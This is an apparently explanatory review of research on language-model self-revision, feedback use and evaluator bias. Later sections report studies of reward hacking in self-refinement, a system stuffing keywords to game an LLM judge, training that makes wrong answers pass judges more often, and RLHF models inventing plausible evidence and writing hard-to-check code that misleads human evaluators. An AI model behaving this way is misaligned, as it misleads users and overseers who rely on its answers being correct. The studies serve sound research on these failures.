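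*AhaPro* (2026) looks at revision within a single response, using rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words. It compares the first answer a model favors in its reasoning with its final answer. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones, a net gain of 8.4 percentage points. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 3 of 99 wrong first answers and had no net gain, if one change between two closely related forms of the same phrase doesn't count as a correction. These figures cover only responses in which the model visibly favored one answer before the end.

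*AstroAlertBench* (2026) gave models a second pass at classifying astronomical observations. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 corrected enough answers for a statistically significant improvement and changed no right answers to wrong ones, both with and without extended reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did not improve significantly, and with extended reasoning it changed some right answers to wrong ones as well as correcting others. Gemini 2.5 Flash had six right answers and 29 wrong ones both before and after the second pass. With only 35 observations, seeing no right answers become wrong is still compatible with this happening about 10 percent of the time.

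## When revision does better than starting again

A revision that fixes more answers than it breaks can still be a poor use of computing, because fresh attempts might have fixed even more. Suppose the wedding planner has found a bad seating plan and has more computing available. With the same amount of computing, the model can revise that plan or start from scratch, perhaps several times.

A revision that uses as much compute as m fresh attempts does better than them only if its fix rate exceeds pass@m, the chance that at least one of those attempts succeeds. The table gives the required fix rate.

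| Success probability of a fresh attempt (p) | Revision costs as much as 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 51% | 66% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 3% |

Assuming the planner can recognize a good seating, a revision that takes as much compute as two fresh seatings is therefore worthwhile only if it fixes more than 51 percent of the bad ones. The required fix rate is much lower on hard prompts, where fresh attempts rarely succeed. But drafts for hard prompts may also contain less that is worth keeping, so a prompt's difficulty isn't enough to decide between revising and starting again.

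### How much of a draft is worth keeping

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right 90 percent of the time. A fresh attempt then succeeds 35 percent of the time. If the first mistake in a draft is at step eight, and the model knows this, it can keep seven steps and redo three. This revision succeeds 73 percent of the time and requires about a third as much writing. If the mistake is at step one, the model has nothing to keep and the chance of success is 35 percent again. If the model keeps a bad first step because it hasn't noticed the mistake, the revision will almost certainly fail.

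*Detection Is Not Enough* measured how often LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, started correctly on grade-school math problems that it went on to get wrong. A program checked every equation the model wrote. Only 32.9 percent of the wrong solutions contained a false equation, and in about half of those, the first equation was already false. By this count, at most 16 percent of the wrong solutions had a correct beginning that a revision could keep.

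In most of the other failures, the arithmetic was correct. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model began by multiplying 16 by 3. Every equation that followed was true, but the model's answer was $82 instead of $18.

The 16 percent figure may be too low, because a model can take several sound steps and then subtract where it should have added. All the equations would be true, so the program would find no error and the sound steps wouldn't count as a correct beginning. The figure may also differ for stronger models. LLaMA-2-7B-chat solved only 28 percent of the test problems on its first attempt, and a better model might make more small slips in otherwise good solutions.

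The paper also tests whether diagnosing each failure makes retries more useful. The diagnosis determined which worked examples the model saw before it tried again. Of 1,068 failures on the training problems, retries with a diagnosis fixed 18.5 percent and plain retries fixed 15.1 percent. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to only about 36 problems.

### Revising eight answers before a vote

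*Refining Over Resampling*, from August 2026, makes a much stronger case for revision. Its method starts with eight independent solutions to a math problem and puts each through four rounds of revision. In each round, the model extends or rewrites the solution, criticizes the result and writes a corrected version. The method then selects the most common of the eight final answers. The same model performs every step, without further training or a separate checker.

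The paper compares this with a majority vote over eight unrevised solutions, and with best-of-N, in which a reward model with 32 billion parameters picks one of the eight. The table gives average accuracy over five sets of math problems.

| Model | Majority vote | Best-of-N | Revision, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 15.0% | 25.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 23.3% | 24.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
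| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 42.2% | 44.6% |

Revision had the best average for every model, although for Llama it beat best-of-N on only two of the five sets and did worse on two. The largest gain was on a set of 500 competition problems, where Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 29.4 percent with a vote and 58.0 percent with revision.

Very little of that gain came from the criticism. With the critique step removed, the same model still scored 55.6 percent by rewriting alone. Repeated rewriting may have improved the mathematics, but it may also have put more answers into a form the scoring software could read.

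The vote offset some of the bad revisions. For some models and rounds, revision spoiled more individual solutions than it fixed. On a geometry problem whose answer was 28 degrees, one solution was right after the second and third rounds but wrong after the fourth. Five of the eight solutions still ended at 28, and the three wrong answers were all different, so 28 won the vote.

The paper presents another solution to that problem as an example of a successful critique, but the example is unconvincing. The answer was already 28 before the critique. The critique proposed an equation that would have made the angle negative, and the rewritten solution treated the wrong two angles of the triangle as equal but still gave 28.

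### Whether the gains survive an equal budget

Majority voting used far less computing. It needed eight responses per problem, while revision needed 104 (eight initial solutions, each followed by three more responses in each of four rounds). The later responses also have longer prompts, which include the earlier work.

*Refining Over Resampling* divides the gain in accuracy by the additional computing, measured in trillions of arithmetic operations. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, revision was 5.56 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and used 2,624 trillion additional operations, a gain of about 2.1 points per thousand trillion. The paper acknowledges that the comparison doesn't hold computing equal, so a positive result shows only that accuracy rose when the model did more computing.

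The same calculation can be applied to the step from one answer to a vote over eight. The table uses the paper's published averages.

| Model | Points gained per 1,000 units: one answer → vote over eight | Vote over eight → revision, then vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.3 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Ministral-8B | 21.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.8 | 2.1 |

For three of the four models, voting had raised accuracy more per unit of computing than revision then did. A larger vote might still not have beaten revision, because the first few votes usually help the most. If eight samples take eight times as much computing as one, revision used roughly 6 to 34 times as much computing as voting, depending on the model, so a fair test would compare revision with a vote among about 50 to 270 samples.

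The paper gives a reason to doubt that so many samples would have helped. It grouped Qwen2.5-Math-7B's solutions to one competition by similarity of wording, and the average number of groups per problem rose only from 1.2 with two samples to about 2.5 with 32. Further samples mostly repeated the same lines of reasoning. However, solutions with similar wording can reach different answers, so the number of groups doesn't show how a larger vote would turn out. The case for revision is strongest for Qwen2.5-1.5B, because a vote over eight samples was hardly better than a single answer.

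More rounds of revision did not reliably raise scores. With eight solutions per problem, Ministral-8B scored 45 percent on one problem set after two rounds, 35 percent after three, 42.5 percent after four and 40 percent after five. *Refining Over Resampling* shows that revising solutions and then voting can beat a vote among a few unrevised solutions, but it does not establish whether this beats resampling with the same amount of compute.

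### Going back to the task

Criticizing a draft keeps the model's attention on it, which is a disadvantage if the whole approach is wrong. Wan, Zhou and colleagues tested an alternative called Self-Thought in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026). The model first restates the task as a template that lists its variables, constraints and problem type. It then writes a new answer using the template, the original question and the draft.

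They compared this with Self-Refine, a method from 2023. The table shows average accuracy after one round on five tasks, including number puzzles, chess problems and competition math.

| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Self-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 72% |

The difference was especially large on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Self-Refine reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 39 to 26 percent, because it corrected 11 percent of all answers but spoiled 24 percent. Self-Thought corrected 51 percent and spoiled 2 percent, which raised accuracy to 88 percent.

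These results favor restating the task over criticizing the draft, but they don't show that the draft was useful. The template might have helped a fresh attempt just as much. Wan and colleagues also report that Self-Thought did at least as well as majority voting, but they matched the two methods on number of answers rather than computation, and each Self-Thought answer also required a template.

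A template can also help a different model. Wan and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a template that GPT-4o-mini had written during a successful correction, and Llama's accuracy on Game of 24 rose from 19 to 100 percent. But the template gave Llama outside information, and selecting a successful correction required knowing which answers were right.

### Finding faults and repairing them

*REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies how much difference such information makes. It notes that about 10 percent of roughly 159,000 real queries to ChatGPT asked for some kind of refinement. Its test has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including math, law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 judges that it meets all of them.

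Each model wrote a first answer and could revise it up to four times. In one version of the test, the model had to decide for itself what to change and when to stop. In the other, it was told which requirements its last answer had failed.

| Model | First answer | Revising alone | Told what to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
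| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Gemini gained only 1.8 points when it revised on its own, but over 65 points when it was told what to fix. When Lee and colleagues gave it the full checklist without saying which requirements it had failed, it reached 75.8 percent. The checklist therefore accounted for about 45 points of the gap between revising alone and revising with feedback, and identifying the failed requirements accounted for another 19.

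Lee and colleagues conclude that strong models can repair their answers but have trouble finding what needs repair. When the researchers revealed only half of the checklist, models dealt with the requirements they could see but still struggled with the others. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning became about 70 percent shorter after its first answer. It spent the later turns mostly confirming that the existing answer was consistent and did little to look for a better one.

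The near-perfect scores probably overstate how well models fix a fault once they know where it is. Language models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, with human review, so a requirement may contain part of the solution. GPT-4.1 also graded the revised answers against the same requirements the models had just seen.

There is other evidence that models miss their own faults. Huang (2026), in *ReFlect*, had Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B stop every three steps and go through a short checklist about their progress. Huang audited 100 of these reflections, and in 90 of them the models reported no problem. Reflection changed the answer in only one of 120 runs, and it did not improve on the same model working without it in any of the six subject areas.

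In a larger comparison, Huang ran each of the two models on 300 problems. Three rounds of Self-Refine averaged 13.4 percent, against 15.0 percent for a single direct answer. The difference is small and comes from one run, but the extra computing clearly did not improve the score. Reflexion, which tries again using feedback from the environment, such as code test results, averaged 19.2 percent.

### When better detection is not enough

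In *Detection Is Not Enough*, retrying was a bigger problem for the weak model than finding the wrong answers. Retries corrected only 12.3 percent of the wrong answers that the detector flagged and spoiled 74.6 percent of the right answers it flagged. By the resting-point formula, replacing flagged answers raises accuracy only if more than 85.9 percent of them are wrong. The detector just met this condition, since 87.6 percent of the answers it flagged were wrong. Of 540 flagged answers, the retries corrected 58 and spoiled 50, for a net gain of eight on a test of 1,319 problems.

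The paper estimates that a perfect detector would have added about 66 solved problems with the same number of retries. Doubling the repair rate while keeping the existing detector would have added about as many. Both estimates assume that the other rates stay the same, which may be wrong because a better detector would flag different kinds of mistakes.

This seems to contradict Lee and colleagues' *REFINEBENCH*, but the two studies gave models very different help. *REFINEBENCH* told strong models exactly which requirements they had missed, while *Detection Is Not Enough* showed a weak model better-chosen examples before a new attempt. Knowing that its answer is wrong helps a model only if it can produce a better one.

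### Feedback that models fail to use

Feedback can be much more detailed than a verdict without containing the answer. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested how well models use such feedback. When a model got a question wrong, GPT-4.1 mini received the attempt, the correct answer and, where one existed, a full solution. It explained what had gone wrong, and software removed the final answer if the explanation included it. The tested model could try up to ten times and could see all its earlier answers and the feedback on them.

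Detailed feedback helped considerably. On a set of competition math problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 percent accuracy, almost 27 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. But every model fell short of the accuracy Jiang and colleagues estimated it would reach if it used all the feedback correctly. On the competition problems, even the best models were 15 to 25 percent below that level.

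Bad feedback explained only part of the shortfall. Jiang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini classify the questions that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. o4-mini attributed 63 to 100 percent of these failures, depending on the version and the test, to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96 percent of the classifications they checked.

The models often stayed with one or two options over many rounds, even after feedback that those options were wrong. On a four-option question, ruling out each rejected option would guarantee the right answer by the fourth attempt.

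To break this pattern, Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature with each round, which made little difference. They also had the model generate 25 answers per round, discarded any it had already tried, and picked one of the rest at random. This worked better but didn't close the gap. It also required many more samples, so it doesn't show that feedback takes less compute than starting again.

It is unclear why the models sometimes failed to use the feedback. Neither their confidence in their first answers nor their likely familiarity with the subject predicted whether they would use it. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so if a model repeats the same wrong answer after several rounds of good feedback, trying another model may be more useful than giving more feedback.

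The experiment also leaves out the risk of spoiling right answers, because only wrong ones went back to the model.

### Training models to correct themselves

The methods so far use models as they are, but developers can also train a model to revise. Reinforcement learning can do this by rewarding an answer and its revision together. *Refining Over Resampling* describes two examples. SCoRe (2024) applies reinforcement learning over several turns to improve how a model corrects its own answers. ReVISE (2025) trains a model to judge its answer and decide whether to stop or continue.

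Such training requires access to the model's weights, a large supply of problems, and a reward that reliably distinguishes good revisions from bad ones. If the checker accepts wrong answers, training rewards those too. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can score well by getting the first answer right and repeating it, which raises accuracy without teaching the model to correct mistakes.

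A model trained to correct its own answers can still spoil as many as it fixes. Wan and colleagues tested S²R, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to teach models to check and correct their answers. Over five rounds on 30 competition problems from 2024, it corrected a wrong answer six times and changed a right answer to a wrong one six times. On 30 problems from 2025, it made four corrections and spoiled five right answers. The sample is small, and Wan and colleagues were comparing S²R with their own method, so this is weak evidence about trained self-correction in general.

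## How revision makes wrong answers more convincing

A revision can make a wrong answer more convincing without correcting it. Suppose a museum visitor asks for a clock's serial number and the model wrongly guesses 40718. When the visitor asks for a better answer, the model repeats the guess and adds that the maker stamped the number on the back plate and that its format fits the clock's age.

When a model revises a wrong answer, the same error can persist, the model can become more confident in it, and readers can become more likely to believe it. Each effect needs its own evidence because one can happen without the others. For example, a reader may find the revised reply more convincing even if the model is no more confident in its answer than before.

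### More accepted errors at the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A reader accepts all the right answers and 40 percent of the wrong ones. The model then revises every answer. It still gets 60 right, but the wrong answers now read better and the reader accepts 60 percent of them.

| | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all accepted | 60 | 60 |
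| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 24 |
| All answers accepted | 76 | 84 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 21% | 29% |

Revision here raises e, the rate at which wrong answers are accepted, from 0.4 to 0.6, whereas the earlier false-pass examples held it fixed. Accepted errors therefore rise from 16 to 24 percent of all answers. The reader's approval rate also rises, from 76 to 84 percent, so anyone who tracks only approval may conclude that the revision worked.

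Revision can also raise accuracy, which leaves fewer wrong answers for readers to accept. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* found such gains for some models. If a reader accepts 60 percent of wrong answers, accuracy would have to reach about 73 percent to bring accepted errors back down to 16 per 100 answers.

### Why the same wrong answer survives

Models seldom take back an answer, even when they have the knowledge to reject it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, collected wrong answers that three small models had given to questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". They kept only the answers that the model contradicted when asked about the facts separately, for example by giving a different birthplace. Then they put each wrong answer at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue.

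Llama-3.1-8B retracted about 25 percent of its wrong answers on one set of questions and 15 percent on another. Qwen2.5-7B retracted 11 percent and 3 percent, and Olmo2-7B retracted 13 percent and 1.5 percent.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier on questions from other sources to tell true answers from false ones using the model's internal activity. The classifier gave high scores to right answers and to wrong answers that the model let stand, but low scores to wrong answers that the model retracted. Yang and Jia call this signal the model's internal belief. The models retracted more than 70 percent of all answers when Yang and Jia shifted the activity toward "false" at the last token of the answer, and almost none when they shifted it toward "true".

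The shift toward "false" made the models more likely to retract answers but no better at choosing which ones to retract. In one version of the test, Llama retracted 97 percent of the wrong answers, but about half of the answers it retracted were right. Training on examples of good retractions worked better, because the models retracted more wrong answers while still keeping right ones.

Sometimes the model stops writing too soon. On the first set of questions, Llama ended its reply right after the answer 74 percent of the time. When Yang and Jia added the word "is" to make it continue, it retracted 57 percent of the wrong answers. The same change made no difference on the second set.

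The experiment shows why an error can go unmentioned within one reply, but nobody asked these models to revise. It is less clear what happens when somebody does. Tao and colleagues found that models changed another model's answer more often than their own, and that this difference was much larger than for people. This doesn't necessarily mean that models favor their own work, since a model that rereads the same question is likely to reach the same answer. The draft can also make the revision worse. In *Contextual Drag*, GPT-OSS-20B became gradually less accurate as it refined its solutions, whereas voting among independent solutions made it more accurate.

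*Why LLMs can't self-correct without grounding*, a post by DeVilling on the forum LessWrong, reports a similar informal observation. DeVilling asked three small models to improve their answers ten times in a row, in 144 sequences, and called the result the "Mirror Loop". Late edits were about 55 percent smaller than early ones, and wrong answers often remained while the text became tidier. But edits would also shrink if a model had settled on a right answer, and the post doesn't count how many errors remained.

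### Whether the model becomes more confident

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and reports an average confidence of 60 percent. If five rounds of revision raise its average confidence to 80 percent but leave its accuracy unchanged, it has become overconfident by 20 percentage points.

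A researcher would have to record the model's confidence after every round and compare it with the share of right answers to detect this. Yang and Jia measured the internal signal only after a single answer, so their results don't show whether revision strengthens it. Models that grade their own work can raise their grades when the work has not improved. This evidence is indirect, because a model may give a revised answer a higher grade without assigning it a higher probability of being correct.

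Repetition can also make an answer look more certain than it is. Successive revisions aren't independent, and 40718 may remain after five of them only because the model never rechecked it. A user who sees the same number each time might still count the revisions as five confirmations.

### What the critic can see

A critic that can't verify a serial number in a reply can still detect that the reply gives no reasons, rambles or sounds unsure. The model then adds a reason, tidies the structure and removes the expressions of doubt. The critic rates the new version higher, although neither the model nor the critic has checked the number. If the same model writes and criticizes, whatever caused it to make the error will often cause it to miss the error as well.

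This would explain why self-refinement improves some kinds of writing more than reasoning. Wan and colleagues reprint figures from the original Self-Refine paper in which GPT-4's score for writing dialogue rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while gains on reasoning tasks were much smaller. They attribute the difference to the models' limited ability to identify errors.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that a critic's scores can diverge from human judgment. The experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge commented on the essay and scored it from 1 to 10, and then the author rewrote it. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could see, which produced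 92 series of essays per model.

They then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same criteria. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revisions much higher than the people did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's held steady. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores leveled off after one revision or eventually fell.

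Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and the judge share the same weaknesses because they are the same model. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-3.5's scores stayed close to the human ones when it scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones was also no longer statistically significant when the author and the judge could see different numbers of earlier rounds. Perhaps a judge that has asked for a change and then sees it made tends to give a higher score, whether or not the essay is better.

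The gap was smaller for GPT-4, and the scores people gave its later essays were rising. The experiment measured essay quality, and essays have no single right answer, so it doesn't show that anyone came to believe something false.

A judge's scores can also rise without bias toward its own advice. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of scientific peer review, model reviewers gave rejected papers higher scores on average after authors revised them in response to the reviewers' comments. The average rose by 0.30 points for 22 papers written by models and by 0.36 for 35 written by people. But these papers had been rejected partly because their first scores were low, and papers with unusually low scores tend to score higher on a second review even if nothing has changed.

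*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a clearer case, a system that repeatedly rewrote its own prompts to get better scores from an LLM judge. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, so the system began every explanation with a standard introduction full of them. This raised the scores but added nothing of substance to the explanations.

### A newer test with right and wrong answers

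*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) used grade-school math problems, where software could check each answer against a known solution. Qwen3-4B wrote answers and judged them without seeing the solutions. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 percent. Models not involved in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers afterward.

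| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Three judges from different companies, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

Rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval, with the rest of the method unchanged, removed the effect and raised accuracy by about three percentage points. So the effect came from training on the judge's verdicts.

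Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without writing out its reasoning. The pass rate can exceed accuracy only because the judge accepts wrong answers, so the gap between the two cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. At 20 percent accuracy, the gap can reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured about 74. When the model could reason first, accuracy started at 84 percent and the gap was about nine points.

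The judge's procedure mattered more than which model served as the judge. When told to recompute the answer, the judge still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only 1.2 percent. The judge could evidently solve most of these problems, but seeing another answer first influenced its own. Making the judge commit first has a drawback on harder problems, because a judge that gets the answer wrong itself will reject a correct one.

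Zhou tested the effects of training and used models as judges, so the study is evidence that errors can become more acceptable to evaluators without a change in accuracy. It didn't measure the effects of revising individual answers or showing them to people.

### When people judge the answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested human evaluators and compared models with 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to write responses that people rate highly, usually using scores from a reward model that predicts human ratings. Like Zhou, Wen and colleagues studied training, not revision.

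In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult a passage from the story. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run it. The table counts only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

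| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the models more accurate. On the story questions, Wen and colleagues found that the trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Before training, a model might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other, which revealed the error. The students evaluating programs made more mistakes on the trained model's programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540).

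A later reanalysis casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would make wrong answers more convincing. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 87 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the stories at all. A model trained under these conditions can learn to sound convincing even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

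Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time with the full stories, a newer model and room for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the other two training setups. They report that the original paper's first author said withholding the story from the reward model was intentional, because human judges in earlier work had not seen it either.

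The human acceptance rates still describe how people judged the answers they saw. They show that people can accept far more wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound convincing. But the size of the effect depends on an unusual setup, so it's a poor estimate of the effect of normal training and an even worse one of the effect of revision.

### How conversation changes people's answers

In the experiments so far, evaluators read a finished answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people instead discussed questions about science, logic and probability with an assistant that followed instructions to argue for a particular answer.

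In one experiment with 420 students, the last question was one that each student had already answered correctly, with confidence averaging 95 percent. The assistant always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded 42 percent of the students who had a conversation with it, compared with 17 percent of those who saw only a hint that labeled the wrong answer correct and gave no reasons.

Experience with the assistant helped only when the students found out whether their answers were right. With that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions persuaded 21 percent in conversation, compared with 67 percent for one that had always been right. Without feedback, the figures were 48 and 38 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

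In another of the experiments, 123 students had their last conversation about a question they had been unsure of. The assistant always argued against their first answer, so it was right about half the time. The students' average confidence in their answers rose from 21 to 76 percent, but their accuracy did not improve, going from 51 to 47 percent.

The conversations were longer than the hints, and they also included reasons and replies to objections over several messages. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. GPT-5 persuaded people more often (83 against 65 percent) and its messages were about four times as long, but it also wrote faster and may have had more knowledge about the questions. Longer conversations were slightly less persuasive in one experiment, and length made no clear difference in another.

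Length therefore doesn't reliably explain why readers trust an answer. The convincing wrong answers in Zhou's study were even shorter, on average, after training than before it. Reasons seem to matter more, at least when the reader is a model. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models changed their answers more often when objections included more reasoning, whether or not the reasoning was correct. Those objections also led models to correct more of their mistakes, so a rule of distrusting long explanations would reject useful ones.

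None of these experiments measures how strongly people believe a wrong answer after each round of revision, and searches of preprints from 2025 onward found none that does. Pan and colleagues' design could be adapted to do this. A researcher would collect wrong answers, have the model revise each one several times, and show each reader only one version. With 100 readers for each version, the test would detect a rise in acceptance from 40 to 60 percent about four times in five. It would also need to include right answers, to show whether readers had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more willing to accept any answer.

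### When clearer writing exposes the error

Better presentation can also help a reader find the mistake. Suppose the wedding planner receives a seating plan as a long paragraph that mentions Ben's neighbors in different sentences. If a revision lists the guests in order around the table without changing the plan, the planner can see that Ben is next to someone he has to avoid.

Wen and colleagues give a similar example from programming. Before training, the model wrote a wrong program that did its main check in a separate, clearly named function, where evaluators could easily find the error. The program often failed their first test. After training, the model solved the same problem incorrectly with nested loops that were hard to follow. This program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full test suite, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier program.

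Here the program that was harder to read was more convincing, so fluency and readability can have opposite effects. But Chandna and colleagues suggest the code may have been tangled for another reason, because the training software limited programs to 384 tokens and this could have encouraged the model to write denser ones.

In Jones and colleagues' experiment with hints, reasons helped some people resist a wrong answer. On the first four questions, among students who received no feedback, the assistant persuaded 81 percent of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer and 48 percent when it argued for a false one. Hints without reasons persuaded 25 percent when they were true and 32 percent when they were false. The students had been confident about these questions, so they may have known enough to find faults in the assistant's reasons. On questions where students had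 been unsure, false answers persuaded them about as often as true ones.

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people likewise moved less toward a model's guess when it was wrong, but there was no evidence that people who consulted the model were more accurate than the model alone.

A revision can make an answer more agreeable to read without making it easier to check. *OPD Before RL* (2026) applies this distinction to a model judge that had scored responses highly for claiming to be correct. Under the revised instructions, the judge must give no credit for such claims alone and must quote the lines that support each point it accepts. The museum visitor could likewise ask for a photograph of the stamped number, since that would settle the question and another paragraph about the clockmaker would not.

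## Training on failed attempts: the right answer or a refusal

Developers can train a model on its own failed attempts, either to solve similar prompts or to refuse them. The usual form of reinforcement learning does neither, because the model learns nothing from a prompt if every attempt at it fails.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same prompt, a checker gives each one a reward, and the software compares each reward with the group's average:

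advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model attempts the wedding seating eight times, earning a reward of 1 for each good seating and 0 for each bad one. If two are good, the average reward is 0.25, so each good seating has an advantage of about 1.7 and each bad one about −0.6. If all eight are bad, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Changing the reward for a bad seating from 0 to −1 doesn't help, because all eight rewards still equal their average.

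Hard prompts therefore contribute little. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all eight attempts in a group fail 6 percent of the time when p = 0.3, 66 percent when p = 0.05 and 92 percent when p = 0.01. In *LatentRevise*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2026) had two models make 32 attempts at each of about 14,000 math problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct failed every attempt on 47 percent of the problems, and Qwen3-8B-Base did so on 26 percent.

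The simplest remedy is to make more attempts at those prompts. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. When all eight attempts at a math problem failed, the model made eight more, either from the original prompt or from a prompt that listed its earlier answers and warned that they were wrong. Any successful extra attempts replaced some of the failures in the group, so the advantages were no longer all zero. The table shows the models' average accuracy on six math tests without hints.

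| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 34.8% | 44.0% |
| With extra attempts | 36.5% | 41.7% |
| With extra attempts and a list of wrong answers | 39.6% | 49.0% |

The list helped both models, while plain extra attempts helped only the smaller one. But ruling out a few wrong answers helps only if the model has some other way to reach the right one. Ruling out eight serial numbers for the museum clock would still leave millions of possibilities.

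### Learning from the known answer

In this kind of training, the checker usually compares the model's answer with a reference, so the developers already have the right answer. They lack a solution that leads to it. Rao and colleagues proposed correcting failed attempts, and Guo and colleagues do this with the help of the known answer:

1. They take a failed attempt and keep the first 80 percent of its reasoning. The model represents each token of this text as a list of numbers, called an embedding.
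2. They adjust the embeddings in up to ten steps without changing the model itself. The adjustments make the known answer more likely and the original wrong ending less likely, while keeping the original reasoning probable.
3. The model writes a new ending from the adjusted embeddings. If the ending doesn't reach the known answer, they discard it.
4. They replace each adjusted embedding with the closest real token and use the resulting text for training.

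The method risks producing reasoning invented to fit the answer. In step 2, the adjustments could hide the answer in numbers that correspond to no readable text. Guo and colleagues make this harder by requiring every adjusted embedding to be a weighted average of real token embeddings.

This restriction doesn't make the reasoning valid, and step 3 checks only the final answer. By the false-pass formula, such a check is least reliable on prompts where the model hardly ever succeeds, which are the only prompts this method uses. Searching with the answer already known may make false passes even more common. Step 4 can also change the reasoning after the model has written the ending, so the two may no longer fit together. Guo and colleagues report that the new endings were longer and contained more self-reflection, but a false derivation can have both features.

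They tested the method by training only on the problems each model had failed 32 times. The table gives averages over four math tests.

| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B, one attempt | Qwen2.5-1.5B, pass@32 | Qwen3-8B, one attempt | Qwen3-8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 46.7% | 18.2% | 64.4% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 14.7% | 44.8% | 19.4% | 62.8% |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 17.7% | 50.7% | 21.0% | 58.9% |
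| GRPO with revised attempts | 18.1% | 53.5% | 22.6% | 65.1% |
| Imitating a copy that saw the answer | 7.1% | 40.4% | 16.1% | 60.4% |

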